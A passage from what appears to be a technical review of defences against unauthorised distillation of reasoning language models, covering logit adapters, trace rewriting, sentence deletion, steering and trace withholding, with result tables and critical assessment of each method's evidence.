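| CommonsenseQA | −0.1 | −9.0 | −39.0 |

The defence barely reduced the teacher's performance, and it harmed students on tasks well beyond the arithmetic it was trained on. The students' losses are harder to interpret because Li and colleagues describe the comparison in two ways. In the text, the comparison is with students trained on the undefended teacher's output, but in the caption of the results chart, it is with students that had no distillation at all. Much of the drop may be improvement that the students missed if the text is right, whereas if the caption is right, distillation made them far worse than they were before it.

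The method is also sensitive to the strength $\lambda$. At $10^{-5}$ the protection was modest, at $3\times10^{-5}$ it gave the results above, and at $10^{-4}$ the scores of both teacher and student fell to almost zero. When Dao and colleagues ran the official code, some versions of the teacher fell to about 31% on GSM8K. The usable versions scored 83% to 87%, and their students scored 55% to 57%. An undistilled student in the same set-up scored 43.5%, so distillation still added more than 11 points.

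DOGe did not remove the visible damage either. As an example of a rare failure, Li and colleagues show a trace that mixes languages and makes no sense before it reaches the correct answer. They say that in a typical success the reasoning stays coherent but fills up with doubts and unnecessary checks. They had the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro judge 30 traces from each test, and it rated between 19% and 31% of them unnatural. They give no figure for the undefended teacher, whose long, self-correcting traces might also have been rated unnatural fairly often. *Hiding in Plain Sight* describes DOGe traces that change topic abruptly, and Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, found nonsensical tokens and stray translated words when they reproduced the method.

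ADS is slow and, as Ngo and Chattopadhyay point out, hard to run on vLLM, a popular program for serving models to many users, but the provider can change its strength from one request to the next. DOGe adds almost no computation to each reply, but the provider has to retrain the layer to change the defence's strength.

### Protecting the logits instead of the words

Some distillers can see a teacher's logits as well as its text. A provider can then distort the numbers and leave the words fluent, whereas a defence against text-only distillation has to change the words themselves. Fang and colleagues take advantage of this. They leave the teacher alone and multiply its logits $z$ by a matrix:

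$$z' = (I + AB)\,z$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. A full matrix for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have ten billion entries, so the correction uses two thin matrices instead, $A$ with 32 columns and $B$ with 32 rows. These add about 0.1% to the model's parameters.

To train the matrix, they simulate distillation on a proxy. Let $g$ be the gradient of the proxy's distillation loss when it learns from the original logits, and $g'$ the gradient when it learns from the altered ones. The matrix learns to minimise

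$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(z') \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{\langle g, g' \rangle}{\|g\|\,\|g'\|}$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the correct next token and protects the teacher's accuracy. The second is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 at a right angle and −1 when they are opposed. The cosine began at 1, because the matrix began as the identity, and settled at about −0.2, an angle of a little over 100 degrees, so training on the altered logits moves the proxy slightly against the direction in which the original logits would move it.

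The students learned from both the correct solutions and the teacher's logits, so the natural baseline is a student that learned from the solutions alone. On MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, the defence lowered the score of a Qwen2.5-7B teacher from 53.8% to 50.4%. A student with 3 billion parameters scored 49.4% when it learned from the solutions alone, 50.8% with normal logits added and 44.0% with altered ones. Fang and colleagues tried four distillation methods on three sizes of student, and all twelve students did worse with altered logits than with the solutions alone.

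GSM8K was harder to protect. The 3-billion-parameter student scored 68.4% when trained on the solutions alone, 73.1% to 74.1% with normal logits, and 70.2% to 71.7% with altered logits, depending on the method. The defence removed part of the benefit of the logits, but the student still did better with altered logits than with none.

Fang and colleagues motivate the matrix with a theorem that multiplying the logits by a matrix can never increase the information they carry about the input beyond the correct token. But it need not reduce that information either. Almost any matrix of the form $I + AB$ has an inverse, and someone who knew the inverse could recover the original logits exactly. The matrix therefore protects the teacher by misleading a student that treats the altered logits as if they were the originals. Savani and colleagues make a related objection that a distiller who collects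 enough pairs of inputs and outputs may learn to undo a fixed alteration. Fang and colleagues did not test the matrix against such an attack or against students that see only text.

The altered teacher did write normally. In one example, it counted birds tree by tree where the original had multiplied, and both reached 32.

### Conflict-aware logit adapters

The method that Dao and colleagues published in October 2026, conflict-aware logit adapters (CALA), tries to combine the advantages of the earlier ones. It defends text, like ADS and DOGe, but needs no proxy when the teacher replies, and the provider can adjust its strength without retraining. The teacher stays frozen. A small added network, the adapter, reads the teacher's internal state $h_t$ and produces a correction to the original logits $\tilde{z}_t$:

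$$z_t^{(\delta)} = \tilde{z}_t + \delta\, A_\theta(h_t)$$

Setting $\delta$ to 0 gives the original teacher, and setting it to 1 applies the whole correction.

Dao and colleagues train the adapter with the help of a proxy student. At each step, they copy the proxy and move the copy's weights a short distance in the direction that makes it worse at imitating the teacher's traces. They train the adapter to bring the teacher's distribution closer to the worsened copy's, then discard the copy. They emphasise positions where the proxy is uncertain, because changing an obvious next word would only look like an error.

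Two further losses protect the quality of the text. One keeps the adapted distribution close to the teacher's original, and the other keeps it compatible with a prediction read from a middle layer of the teacher, which Dao and colleagues expect to favour smooth, unspecialised wording. All these comparisons cover only the 50 most probable tokens under one of the models involved, which is meant to stop training from favouring the very improbable tokens that ADS can let through.

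The aims often conflict, because a step that restores the teacher's original wording also tends to restore its value to a student. If $g_u$ is the gradient of the losses that protect the text and $g_a$ that of the loss that works against distillation, the adapter trains on $g_u + \lambda g_a$, with

$$\lambda = \max\!\Big(0,\; \kappa - \frac{\langle g_u, g_a\rangle}{\|g_a\|^2}\Big)$$

The fraction measures how far the text-protecting step already goes in the anti-distillation direction, and $\kappa$, set to 0.5 in the paper, is the minimum required. If the fraction is 0.7, the step needs no correction and $\lambda$ is 0. If the fraction is 0, $\lambda$ is 0.5. If the gradients conflict and the fraction is −0.4, $\lambda$ is 0.9. The paper proves that this choice of $\lambda$ gives the smallest correction to $g_u$ that guarantees the required progress.

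The adapter adds little time and almost no memory. On one H100 graphics processor, a batch of 64 replies took 25.8 seconds with the plain teacher, 31.5 with CALA and 89.2 with ADS. Peak memory was 20.1, 20.2 and 39.3 gigabytes, respectively. The reported speeds imply that ADS generated about twice as many tokens per batch, so part of its delay came from longer replies.

### How well the tests support CALA

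The main comparison used GSM8K, a Llama-3.2-3B student and three runs for each setting. The student scored 43.5% without distillation. GPT-4o mini rated fluency out of 100, with instructions to ignore whether the mathematics was right.

| Method | Teacher accuracy (%) | Student accuracy (%) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALA | 89.4 | 56.1 | 97.5 |
| | 83.0 | 52.2 | 94.1 |
| | 79.9 | 47.7 | 87.5 |
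| | 68.2 | 39.2 | 79.3 |
| ADS | 89.2 | 60.5 | 96.4 |
| | 84.5 | 56.3 | 88.5 |
| | 79.1 | 50.8 | 64.5 |
| | 66.3 | 40.4 | 36.6 |
| Temperature | 89.4 | 57.5 | 97.3 |
| | 88.5 | 56.8 | 97.0 |
| | 88.3 | 57.7 | 96.4 |
| | 59.8 | 56.1 | 37.4 |

At the first three settings, CALA lowered the student's score by 3 to 4.5 points more than ADS did, and its text was much more fluent than ADS's when the teacher was at about 80%. But with the teacher at 89%, CALA's student scored only 1.4 points lower than a student trained on ordinary samples from the undefended teacher, a difference within the variation between runs. The student fell below its undistilled baseline only at the strongest setting, where the teacher had lost more than 20 points. Savani and colleagues had found that ADS required almost the same drop in the teacher's score to do this.

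The strength is also hard to set. In the original single run, raising $\delta$ from 0.80 to 0.85 cost the teacher 14 points.

Results on the other benchmarks were weaker. On MMLU, CALA's mildest setting left the teacher at 72.2% and the student at 50.9%, practically the same as with ordinary sampling and almost double the 25.6% the student scored without distillation. On MATH, the student never scored above about 14% whichever method the teacher used, so a defence had little room to lower its score.

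It is also uncertain which parts of the method matter. The student scored 34.2% with the full method, 41.0% without the step that worsens the proxy, and 42.0% without the conflict rule, while the teacher's accuracy stayed roughly the same. But 34.2% comes from a single run at the strongest setting, where three runs averaged 39.2% with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, so much of the apparent benefit may be luck. The worsening step is also so small that the worsened proxy must predict almost the same tokens as the original, so the adapter may mostly be pulling the teacher towards a weaker model. Product-of-Experts (PoE), another recent defence, explicitly mixes the teacher's probabilities with a proxy's.

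The fluency scores support the claim that CALA's text is cleaner, but the judge's instructions required a failing mark for any non-English characters, which especially penalised the fault most typical of ADS. Dao and colleagues also checked the soundness of the reasoning by hand in 100 traces, one from each method for each of 50 problems, without knowing which method had produced which. They accepted 36 of the 50 CALA traces as correct, complete and consistent with the answer, against 31 of the 50 ADS traces, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They checked no traces from the undefended teacher, so the audit doesn't show how much either defence reduced soundness.

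Their own examples still show damage, though less of it. ADS traces in the collection repeat "Piston" about 300 times or a single Chinese character about 800 times. One CALA trace breaks off at the stray word "absurd", and another repeats its whole reasoning word for word. At the strongest setting, one contains about a thousand blank lines followed by a wrong answer.

Protection also depended on which model was the student. With Gemma-2-2B, CALA did better than ADS at every setting. With Qwen2.5-3B, the two were about equal at the mild settings, and ADS did much better at the strongest. At that setting, CALA's student scored 67.7% after learning from a teacher that scored only 65.1%. On GPQA, a set of hard four-option science questions, CALA's student scored 27.2% and ADS's scored 31.2%, when both teachers scored 37.9%. Guessing would score 25%, so the teachers had little skill left for a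 student to learn.

Dao and colleagues tested one countermeasure, in which the distiller discards the fifth of the traces that are most surprising to the untrained student. At the strongest setting, this raised the student's score from 38.6% to 41.3% against ADS and from 34.2% to 44.6% against CALA, which is above the 43.5% it scores without distillation. Each result comes from a single run. Dao and colleagues did not test a distiller who rewrites the traces or checks their answers.

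## Can a finished reasoning trace be edited so that it informs a reader but not a student?

A provider can also let the teacher reason normally and edit the trace before anyone sees it. The edit need not change the answer, which the teacher has already worked out. The editor can also write ordinary prose, without the repetition and stray characters that appear when a defence disturbs the choice of each token. This approach works only if the student needs something from the trace that a human reader does not, so that an edit can remove it.

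### Keeping the content and changing the form

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* proposes PART, a method that makes two edits to a trace. It first removes self-talk such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "Let's see", restating any useful content plainly. It then moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the reasoning that supports it. In one example, the original trace opens with "Okay, let's see" and gradually establishes what the problem is asking. The edited trace opens with the goal, checking whether three people with radios can all reach one another, and then describes the set-up.

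The case for removing self-talk comes from the loss that a student minimises in fine-tuning. When the teacher's next token is $y$, the squared length of the gradient with respect to the student's logits is

$$\|\nabla_z \mathcal{L}\|^2 = \sum_i p_i^2 + 1 - 2p_y$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the student gave to token $i$. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the student gave the right one 0.9, the result is 0.02, and if it gave the right one 0.1, the result is 1.62, about 80 times as large. Surprising tokens therefore drive most of the learning. The PART researchers found that students give words like "Hmm" and "Wait" low probabilities and go on doing so throughout training, although the words contain almost no mathematics. Removing them should disrupt the student's training and cost the reader little.

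A large gradient shows that a token is changing the student, but not that the change makes it better at mathematics. "Wait" may matter because a check or a correction often follows it. A student that learns when to write "Wait" may also be learning when to look for a mistake.

Moving conclusions forward is meant to hinder a student because a model can do only a limited amount of computation per token, so it has to write out intermediate steps to reach a hard conclusion. A student trained on traces that put the conclusion first learns to state results before working them out. Human readers don't have this difficulty, and mathematicians routinely state a lemma before they prove it.

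The researchers first had GPT-4o make these edits, then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to do the same job. Beside a teacher the size of DeepSeek-R1, it adds about 4% to the computation. They tested students of up to 32 billion parameters, far larger than in most of this research, on two sets of mathematics problems, one of programming tasks and one of science questions. The average scores (in %) were:

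| Student | Original traces | PART traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.40 | 25.89 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.93 | 42.26 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.80 | 49.76 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 69.76 | 63.65 |

PART reduced the 14-billion-parameter student to the level of a 7-billion-parameter one trained on the original traces. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 hard problems, the largest student fell from 54.17% to 46.88%, or by about two problems. Extra data did not make up the difference, as the 7-billion student scored 43.60% after training on 114,000 edited traces, less than it had scored with 17,000 originals from another collection. But these comparisons are all with students trained on normal traces, not with an undistilled baseline, and a distiller may be quite satisfied with a student that reaches 63.65%.

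Limited evidence suggests that edited traces still inform readers. Under a fairly loose rule for matching text, the edited traces kept 91% of the original, while summaries kept 18%. In 31 questionnaires, most respondents judged PART traces about as informative as the originals and clearly more informative than summaries. Respondents judged how much information a trace contained, but were not tested on whether they could follow the argument or find an error in it.

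### Asking another model to obscure the trace

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) report in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* a much larger effect from simply asking a language model to rewrite the trace. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and the rewriter was gpt-oss-120b, a far larger model. In their simplest instruction, they told the rewriter to make the trace unhelpful for distillation and keep the correct answer.

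They then searched for a better instruction. Over five rounds, another model proposed candidates, and the rewriter applied each one to 100 GSM8K traces. Three small proxy students trained on the rewritten traces and were tested on 100 other problems. The search rewarded only lower student scores, and the candidates that lowered them most guided the next round. The winning instruction asked for an "esoteric, formal, and densely technical lexicon", with the stated aim of "obfuscating its clarity for a non-specialist audience".

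Ma and colleagues also tried changing tokens directly. A model represents each token as a list of numbers. This method shifts those numbers in the direction that raises a proxy student's loss, then replaces each shifted list with the nearest real token. It took more computation than the rewriting prompts and harmed students less.

With the winning instruction, students achieved the following accuracies (%). The last column is for students trained only on the final answers.

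| Test | Student | Normal traces | Rewritten traces | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7 | 8.6 | 5.2 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 |
| MATH | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.2 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 15.4 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44.2 | 13.7 | 10.4 |

The teacher's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 88.8% to 91.6% because the rewriter corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. On MATH it rose by about 22%. Some of that gain may have come from finishing traces that were cut off at the 2,048-token limit, since *Hiding in Plain Sight* found that the same teacher reached this limit on about half of its MATH problems. A provider whose teacher is already its best model has no stronger model to use as the rewriter. When the 7-billion-parameter teacher rewrote its own traces, its accuracy fell to 88.1% and the Llama-3.2-3B student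 scored 30.2%. When gpt-oss-120b was both teacher and rewriter, the student's accuracy fell from 54.5% to 19.9%.

In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) reported a significant loss of quality in the rewriter's output. In the data they examined, the median trace had shrunk from 240 words to 2. Two words are hardly more than the answer, so at least half of those training examples would have contained almost no reasoning. Much of the student's drop in performance may therefore have come from removing the reasoning, and very little from disguising it.

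The results above fit this explanation. Ma and colleagues included students trained on answers alone to show that a distiller gains nothing by discarding the rewritten traces. But students trained on the rewritten traces did little better than those trained on answers alone. When Ma and colleagues asked the teacher to solve the problems in esoteric language, instead of rewriting its traces afterwards, the student scored within 3% of one trained on normal traces. So difficult vocabulary alone may not offer much protection, although a small teacher may have ignored the instruction.

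However, a judge model rated 150 rewritten MATH traces at 3.83 out of 5, on average, for coherence, naturalness and readability, against 4.01 for the originals, which is hard to reconcile with a median of two words. The rewriter may have kept the reasoning on harder MATH problems and dropped it on easier ones, or it may have behaved differently in the two teams' set-ups. Without trace lengths alongside each student's score, the fall to 8.6% is poor evidence that a readable trace can resist distillation.

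The student's score of 8.6% is also suspiciously low. The same Llama model scored 43.5% on GSM8K without distillation in tests by Dao and colleagues. The comparison is rough because their set-up was different, but the student has probably learned to skip reasoning steps that it could already do. Its developer would notice and go back to the undistilled model.

### Editing the structure of the argument

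*Answer-then-Edit* (Li, Pan and colleagues, July 2026) controls more closely what the rewriter is given. A small model first reduces the teacher's trace to a skeleton, which lists short claims and the earlier claims each one depends on. A simple program then randomly merges claims that depend on the same earlier claims, or that follow directly from one another, into blocks of at most a set number of steps. Finally, the teacher turns the blocks back into prose, and the software attaches the original answer.

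The instructions for that last stage again ask for esoteric, densely technical writing. They forbid step-by-step derivations, discourage exact figures before the last line, and tell the model to avoid words such as "therefore" and "because".

Li and colleagues took the idea from cognitive load theory, psychologist John Sweller's account of human learning. According to the theory, people have limited working memory and learn less when a confusing presentation uses it up. Teachers are usually advised to reduce this load, but Li and colleagues make the presentation as taxing as possible. The theory describes people, so if it is right, the method will burden human readers. Its effect on a language model has to be tested by experiment.

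With the same 7-billion-parameter teacher, the method lowered the Llama-3.2-3B student's accuracy from 66.25% to 19.02% on GSM8K and from 15.67% to 8.65% on MATH. The teacher's accuracy did not change. In the same tests, ADS lowered the student's GSM8K accuracy to 28.37%, but also lowered the teacher's from 90.74% to 71.71%.

Further tests measured the effect of each stage. Students trained on the skeleton's claims, simply joined together, scored 44.25%. Rewriting the claims as obscure prose lowered the score to 24.48%, and merging them before rewriting lowered it to 19.02%. Compressing the trace therefore caused almost half of the drop, before any obscure writing or rearrangement.

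On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, three of the four students scored between 4.5% and 9.1%. Guessing would score about 10%, so these students probably often failed to give a usable answer. The low scores reflect damage to the students, but they are not good evidence that the traces hid the teacher's knowledge.

A judge model scored the traces on how closely they resembled human thinking, and the edited traces scored at most 6.2% lower than the originals. The judge was given each edited trace without the question or the original trace, so it could not detect what the edit had left out.

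The printed examples suggest that the teacher did not always follow its instructions. One problem asks how many paws are on the ground when six dogs stand on their back legs and six on all fours. The edited trace opens with "Okay, so I need to figure out", calculates 12 paws and 24 paws, adds them to get 36, and checks the sums. The steps are all there for a reader to follow and for a student to learn. In another example, about which cells in the eye respond to dim light, the original trace considers all ten options. The edited one keeps the fact that rods work in low light but drops the reasons for rejecting most of the others. That is enough for a reader who wants the answer, but not for one who chose "photoreceptor cells" and wants to know why that was too broad.

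Editing took about 51 of the 90 minutes needed to produce the traces on GSM8K, though the whole process was still faster than ADS.

### Deleting the sentences that direct the reasoning

Thought Anchor Removals (TARS), the method in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, deletes a chosen number of sentences from a reasoning trace and leaves the rest unchanged. It targets "thought anchors", a term from earlier research by Paul Bogdan and colleagues for the few sentences that have an unusually strong influence on the rest of a trace. In many of them, the teacher makes a plan or expresses doubt.

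TARS finds them through the teacher's attention. An attention head is a component that, for each token, spreads a set of weights over the earlier text and takes in more information from the places with larger weights. TARS splits a trace into sentences, runs the teacher over it once, and records these weights. For each head $h$, it averages the weights from the tokens of sentence $i$ to those of an earlier sentence $j$, which gives $\bar{A}_h[i,j]$. The attention that sentence $j$ receives from a distance is then

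$$v_h[j] = \operatorname{mean}_{\,i > j+4}\; \bar{A}_h[i,j]$$

The average leaves out the next four sentences, because neighbouring sentences tend to attend to each other anyway.

Most heads spread their attention widely, but some repeatedly return to a handful of sentences. To find these "receiver heads", TARS subtracts the average pattern of all heads and calculates the excess kurtosis of what remains, a statistic that is high when a few values stand far above the others. If a head gave one sentence in ten a value of 1 and the rest 0, its excess kurtosis would be about 5.1. If it gave five of the ten a value of 1, the figure would be −2. The researchers averaged this over 200 traces and kept the 32 heads with the highest results, which they need to do only once for each teacher. A sentence's score is its average over this set $R$ of heads:

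$$\text{score}[j] = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{h \in R} v_h[j]$$

TARS deletes sentences in an order based on their role. Expressions of uncertainty go first, then plans, then self-checks, and finally calculations, recalled facts and other sentences. Within each group, it deletes the sentences with the highest scores first. It never deletes the statement of the problem or the final answer.

Attention therefore matters less than it first appears. Once the number of deletions covers every doubt, plan and check in a trace, TARS removes all of them whatever their scores, and attention only determines which of the remaining sentences go next. The roles can be assigned quite crudely. In their analysis of the traces, the researchers sorted sentences by keywords, so that "wait" marked uncertainty and "alternatively" marked planning, and counted everything unmatched as calculation.

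The teacher's measured accuracy is 88.9% on GSM8K and 54.7% on MATH at every setting. It cannot change, because TARS edits a finished response and protects the line that the test scores. Accuracy therefore doesn't measure whether the reasoning above that line still makes sense.

To justify the approach, the researchers tested whether a student picks up the teacher's anchors. They compared how a teacher and a Llama-3.2-3B student ranked the sentences of 128 MATH traces. The correlation between the rankings rose from 0.70 before distillation to 0.78 after, and the overlap between their top five sentences rose from 0.33 to 0.41. Distillation brought the two closer, but they already agreed on most of the ranking.

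### What TARS does to students and to the trace

As TARS deleted more sentences, student accuracy fell further on GSM8K, and on MATH for two of the three students. TARS also harmed a Qwen3-1.7B student that learned advanced mathematics from a 12-billion-parameter Gemma teacher. It did not reduce students' scores on MMLU-Pro, and it barely affected Llama-3.2-1B on MATH, perhaps because that student scored so low to begin with. After ten deletions per trace on MATH, a Gemma-3-1B student scored 11.9%, while one trained on ADS traces scored 7.9%. However, the ADS teacher had solved only 36.6% of the training problems, compared with 55.6% for the TARS teacher.

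The researchers also deleted sentences at random, which did substantially less harm to a Llama-3.2-3B student. Random deletion often removes arithmetic, because calculation is the most common kind of sentence. The result therefore suggests that losing plans and doubts harms a student more than losing individual sums, which agrees with PART's finding about "Wait". It does not show that attention contributes anything, which would require a comparison with random deletion from within the same groups. A program that removed every sentence containing "wait" or "alternatively" might do about as well as the attention-based method.

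*Hiding in Plain Sight* puts unusual weight on detectability, meaning how easily a distiller could recognise a defended trace and discard it. It uses several measures. Perplexity is high when a separate language model finds the text hard to predict. Wording distance compares the phrases in the edited and original traces, with more weight on rare ones, and runs from 0 for identical phrasing to 1 for no overlap. Meaning distance compares numerical representations of the two texts. A judge model also scored the traces out of 5. The results for TARS on GSM8K were:

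| Sentences deleted (at most) | Judged quality | Perplexity (original = 1) | Wording distance | Meaning distance | Tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.89 | 1.00 | – | – | – |
| 5 | 4.68 | 1.65 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 116 |
| 10 | 3.12 | 2.53 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 256 |
| 15 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 0.73 | 1.13 | 379 |
| 20 | 1.16 | 4.48 | 0.89 | 1.29 | 422 |
| 30 | 1.06 | 6.78 | 0.94 | 1.33 | 437 |

The paper presents TARS as keeping the trace legible to the user, which is fair at five deletions, doubtful at ten and plainly wrong at twenty, where the judge gave the traces close to the lowest possible score. Raising the limit from 20 to 30 deletions removed only 15 more tokens on average, because there was almost nothing left to delete. At these settings, TARS is little different from withholding the trace. Longer traces, such as those on MATH, lose less quality from the same number of deletions.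 Their judged quality fell from 4.62 to 4.05 at ten deletions and 3.00 at twenty.

The comparison with ADS is less useful than it looks. At the mildest setting tested on GSM8K, ADS reduced the teacher's accuracy to 38.6% and its judged quality to 3.04, whereas Savani and colleagues had used it to harm students while keeping the teacher's accuracy at 89%. ADS traces had lower perplexity than both the TARS traces and the originals, but only because endless repetition is easy to predict. A distiller could also treat unusually low perplexity as a warning.

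The paper also proves a limit on how detectable the deletions can be. If each token depends only on the previous $m$ tokens and no token ever has a probability below $\gamma$, then cutting $k$ separate gaps at positions fixed in advance changes the distribution of the text by at most

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le k\,m\,\ln(1/\gamma)$$

The bound does not depend on the length of each gap. When the choice of sentences to delete depends on the text, as it does in TARS, the bound needs an extra term for how closely the two are related. The bound supports using the number of deletions to control the defence, but it gives no practical assurance. With $m$ at 1,000 and $\gamma$ at 0.001, a single gap allows a divergence of about 6,900, whereas a divergence of 10 can be enough to tell two sources of text apart with near certainty.

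### What a reader can follow, a student can learn

All these methods run into the same difficulty. If a customer can follow the argument in an edited trace, a distiller can use a language model that reads at least as well to rewrite the argument in a normal style, then train the student on the result. This fails if the edit has removed information that the model cannot infer, but then the customer does not have that information either.

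Obscure vocabulary is an especially poor defence, because most people find dense technical prose tiring, while language models are trained on a great deal of it. Instructing a model to confuse non-specialists may well do more harm to paying customers than to a distiller who can rewrite the traces with a competent model.

A more promising idea is that readers need less of the trace than students do. Someone checking a solution needs its steps but not the false starts that led to them. A student learning to solve new problems may gain a lot from passages where the teacher expresses doubt, changes its plan or tests a result. PART and TARS both rely on this difference, and the random-deletion test gives some reason to think it exists. PART also kept most of the content, and its students lost between 6 and 12 points on average, compared with more than 40 for the Llama-3.2-3B student on GSM8K under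 the two methods that compressed or rewrote the reasoning. The tests were too different for an exact comparison, but the results are what one would expect if most of the protection came from removing content.

Even where the difference is real, it won't help every reader. TARS first deletes the sentences where a model expresses doubt or drops its plan, and a person supervising an automated agent may care most about those.

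### Changing the style only for suspects

If the same text cannot serve customers and defeat distillers, a provider might give each group different text. Ngo and Chattopadhyay change only the answers to queries that a detector has flagged as suspicious. They build on research by Philip Lippmann and Jie Yang, which found that much of what students gain from reasoning traces comes from imitating their style. Traces written in a bad style might therefore teach students badly, even when the mathematics is right.

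The software uses four styles and picks one for each request, so that a distiller does not see a single consistent pattern. "Scratchpad" is written as informal thinking aloud that never backtracks. "Distractor" opens with an unrelated subject, such as cookery or marine biology, before returning to the problem. "Dead-end" follows a wrong method to a wrong number, then starts again. "Jargon" replaces everyday words with obscure ones.

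A prompt could ask for these styles, but a user could countermand it with another prompt. The researchers instead alter the teacher's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers pass on as it processes each token. For 200 problems, they collected a plain answer and an answer in the chosen style, and took the average difference between the activations for the two. Scaled to length 1, this gives a steering vector $\hat{v}$. While the teacher writes, they add some of it to the activation $x_t$ at each token:

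$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \alpha\,\|x_t\|\,\hat{v}$$

The strength $\alpha$ is between 0.03 and 0.10, so the added part is at most a tenth as large as the activation. They add it at two of the teacher's 48 layers and stop after 50 to 150 tokens, which lets the teacher stabilise and solve the problem. Without that limit, traces in the distractor style rambled and never finished.

The method needs no proxy student and barely affects the speed per token. Twenty GSM8K answers took 236 seconds instead of 200, mainly because they were longer. The accuracy of the teacher, Gemma-3-12B, changed little. On GSM8K, a mixture of the four styles lowered the accuracy of three students by roughly 9% to 11%, and that of the stronger Qwen3-8B by 6% to 7%. The losses were similar on MATH problems and much smaller on multiple-choice questions. The distractor style alone did far more harm on GSM8K, lowering one student's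 accuracy by up to 32%, yet the teacher was more accurate in that style than in any other. But a capable language model could remove the protection by rewriting the traces into good training data.

The defence also depends heavily on the detector. When Ngo and Chattopadhyay altered only some of the training responses, students performed clearly worse only if at least 75% were altered. At 50% or less, they did about as well as with normal traces. A distiller who spreads queries over enough innocent-looking accounts to get half the queries past the detector would therefore lose almost nothing.

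A provider with a detector that good could refuse the suspicious requests. The researchers argue against this because banned distillers would know to open new accounts, while those given spoiled data would waste money until they trained a model and found out. Spoiling the data works only if the answers look genuine. One steered trace describes what seems to be a wallet as a "cutaneous repository conducive to the prophylactic safeguarding of credit-based instruments". A distiller would probably notice that, as would an honest customer whom the detector had flagged by mistake.

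## How much does it help to withhold the reasoning trace?

A provider can show less of the reasoning trace instead of altering it. A distiller who suspects an alteration can discard the trace and train on the rest of the reply, in which case altering the trace protects the teacher no better than withholding it entirely.

### What a customer sees

For the earlier problem about the width and length of a garden, a full trace contains everything the model wrote while solving it, including false starts. A summary might mention only that the model set up and solved a quadratic equation for the width. The bare answer is that the garden is about 5.30 metres wide and 13.59 metres long. A provider can also truncate replies, cutting each one off after a fixed number of tokens.

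At the end of 2026, the main American providers hide the full trace. OpenAI says its users normally see final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions, which are the model's exchanges with other software. According to *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026), the APIs of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic typically return a short summary and the answer. Anyone can still easily get full traces by downloading and running an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1.

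The summaries can be hundreds of tokens long. OpenAI reports how many tokens the hidden reasoning used, so Zhang and colleagues could compare the length of the summaries with that of the hidden traces for GPT-5.4 mini, a small commercial model. When the API returned a summary, its median length was about 592 tokens, and the hidden trace was typically about four times as long.

The final answer often contains working too. In one example, GPT-5.4 mini is asked for the number $k$ that makes two vectors parallel. The model writes out both vectors in its answer, sets up the proportion and solves it to get $k = -1/3$. This gives a student model a complete solution to train on, but not the search that led to it. Only some experiments on withholding the reasoning trace also remove this working.

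### Removing the working from the reply

DistillGuard, Jiang's comparison of defences, removes the reasoning trace. The teacher was Qwen3-14B and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Jiang switched off the teacher's separate reasoning mode, so every defence acted on the visible reply. Jiang collected the teacher's replies to 3,000 mathematics problems, 3,000 programming problems and 4,000 open-ended requests, then applied each defence to all 10,000.

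The nine configurations fall into three categories. For perturbation, another copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct paraphrased the replies at one of three strengths. For poisoning, the teacher wrote plausible but deliberately wrong replies to 5%, 15% or 30% of the prompts. For throttling, Jiang either removed the working or cut replies off at 512 or 1,024 tokens.

The tests were MATH-500; HumanEval+, which has 164 Python problems; and MT-Bench, which has 80 open-ended conversations that a language model marks out of 10. The last column below shows how the same defence affected the teacher's own score, which is the effect a customer would notice.

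| Defence | Student, MATH-500 (%) | Student, HumanEval+ (%) | Student, MT-Bench | Teacher, MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | 78 |
| Paraphrase, mild | 66.0 | 92.7 | 8.08 | 78 |
| Paraphrase, medium | 63.4 | 90.9 | 8.24 | 78 |
| Paraphrase, strong | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 72 |
| Poison 5% | 66.6 | 91.5 | 7.84 | 75 |
| Poison 15% | 65.6 | 89.0 | 7.75 | 68 |
| Poison 30% | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 60 |
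| Remove working | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 13 |
| Truncate at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 68 |
| Truncate at 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 89.0 | 8.11 | 75 |

Removing the working cut the student's MATH-500 score by more than half. In the other 26 combinations of defence and test, the student kept at least 93% of its score. The small differences follow no clear pattern except on MT-Bench, where the score fell as poisoning increased. Several defences reduced the quality of the teacher's replies to customers more than they reduced the student's performance. Poisoning 30% of replies lowered the teacher's MATH-500 score by about 18 points and the student's by about 1. Strong paraphrasing lowered the teacher's HumanEval+ score from 98.8% to about 87%, because the paraphraser broke some of the code.

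However, there may have been little for these defences to prevent. Jiang doesn't report the student's score before distillation, saying only that it was substantially higher than 31.4%. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 71.2% on MATH-500 without further training. Their set-up was different, but the figure suggests that Jiang's student gained nothing in mathematics even from the undefended replies. If so, the mathematics results are very weak evidence of whether paraphrasing, poisoning or truncation can stop a student from learning.

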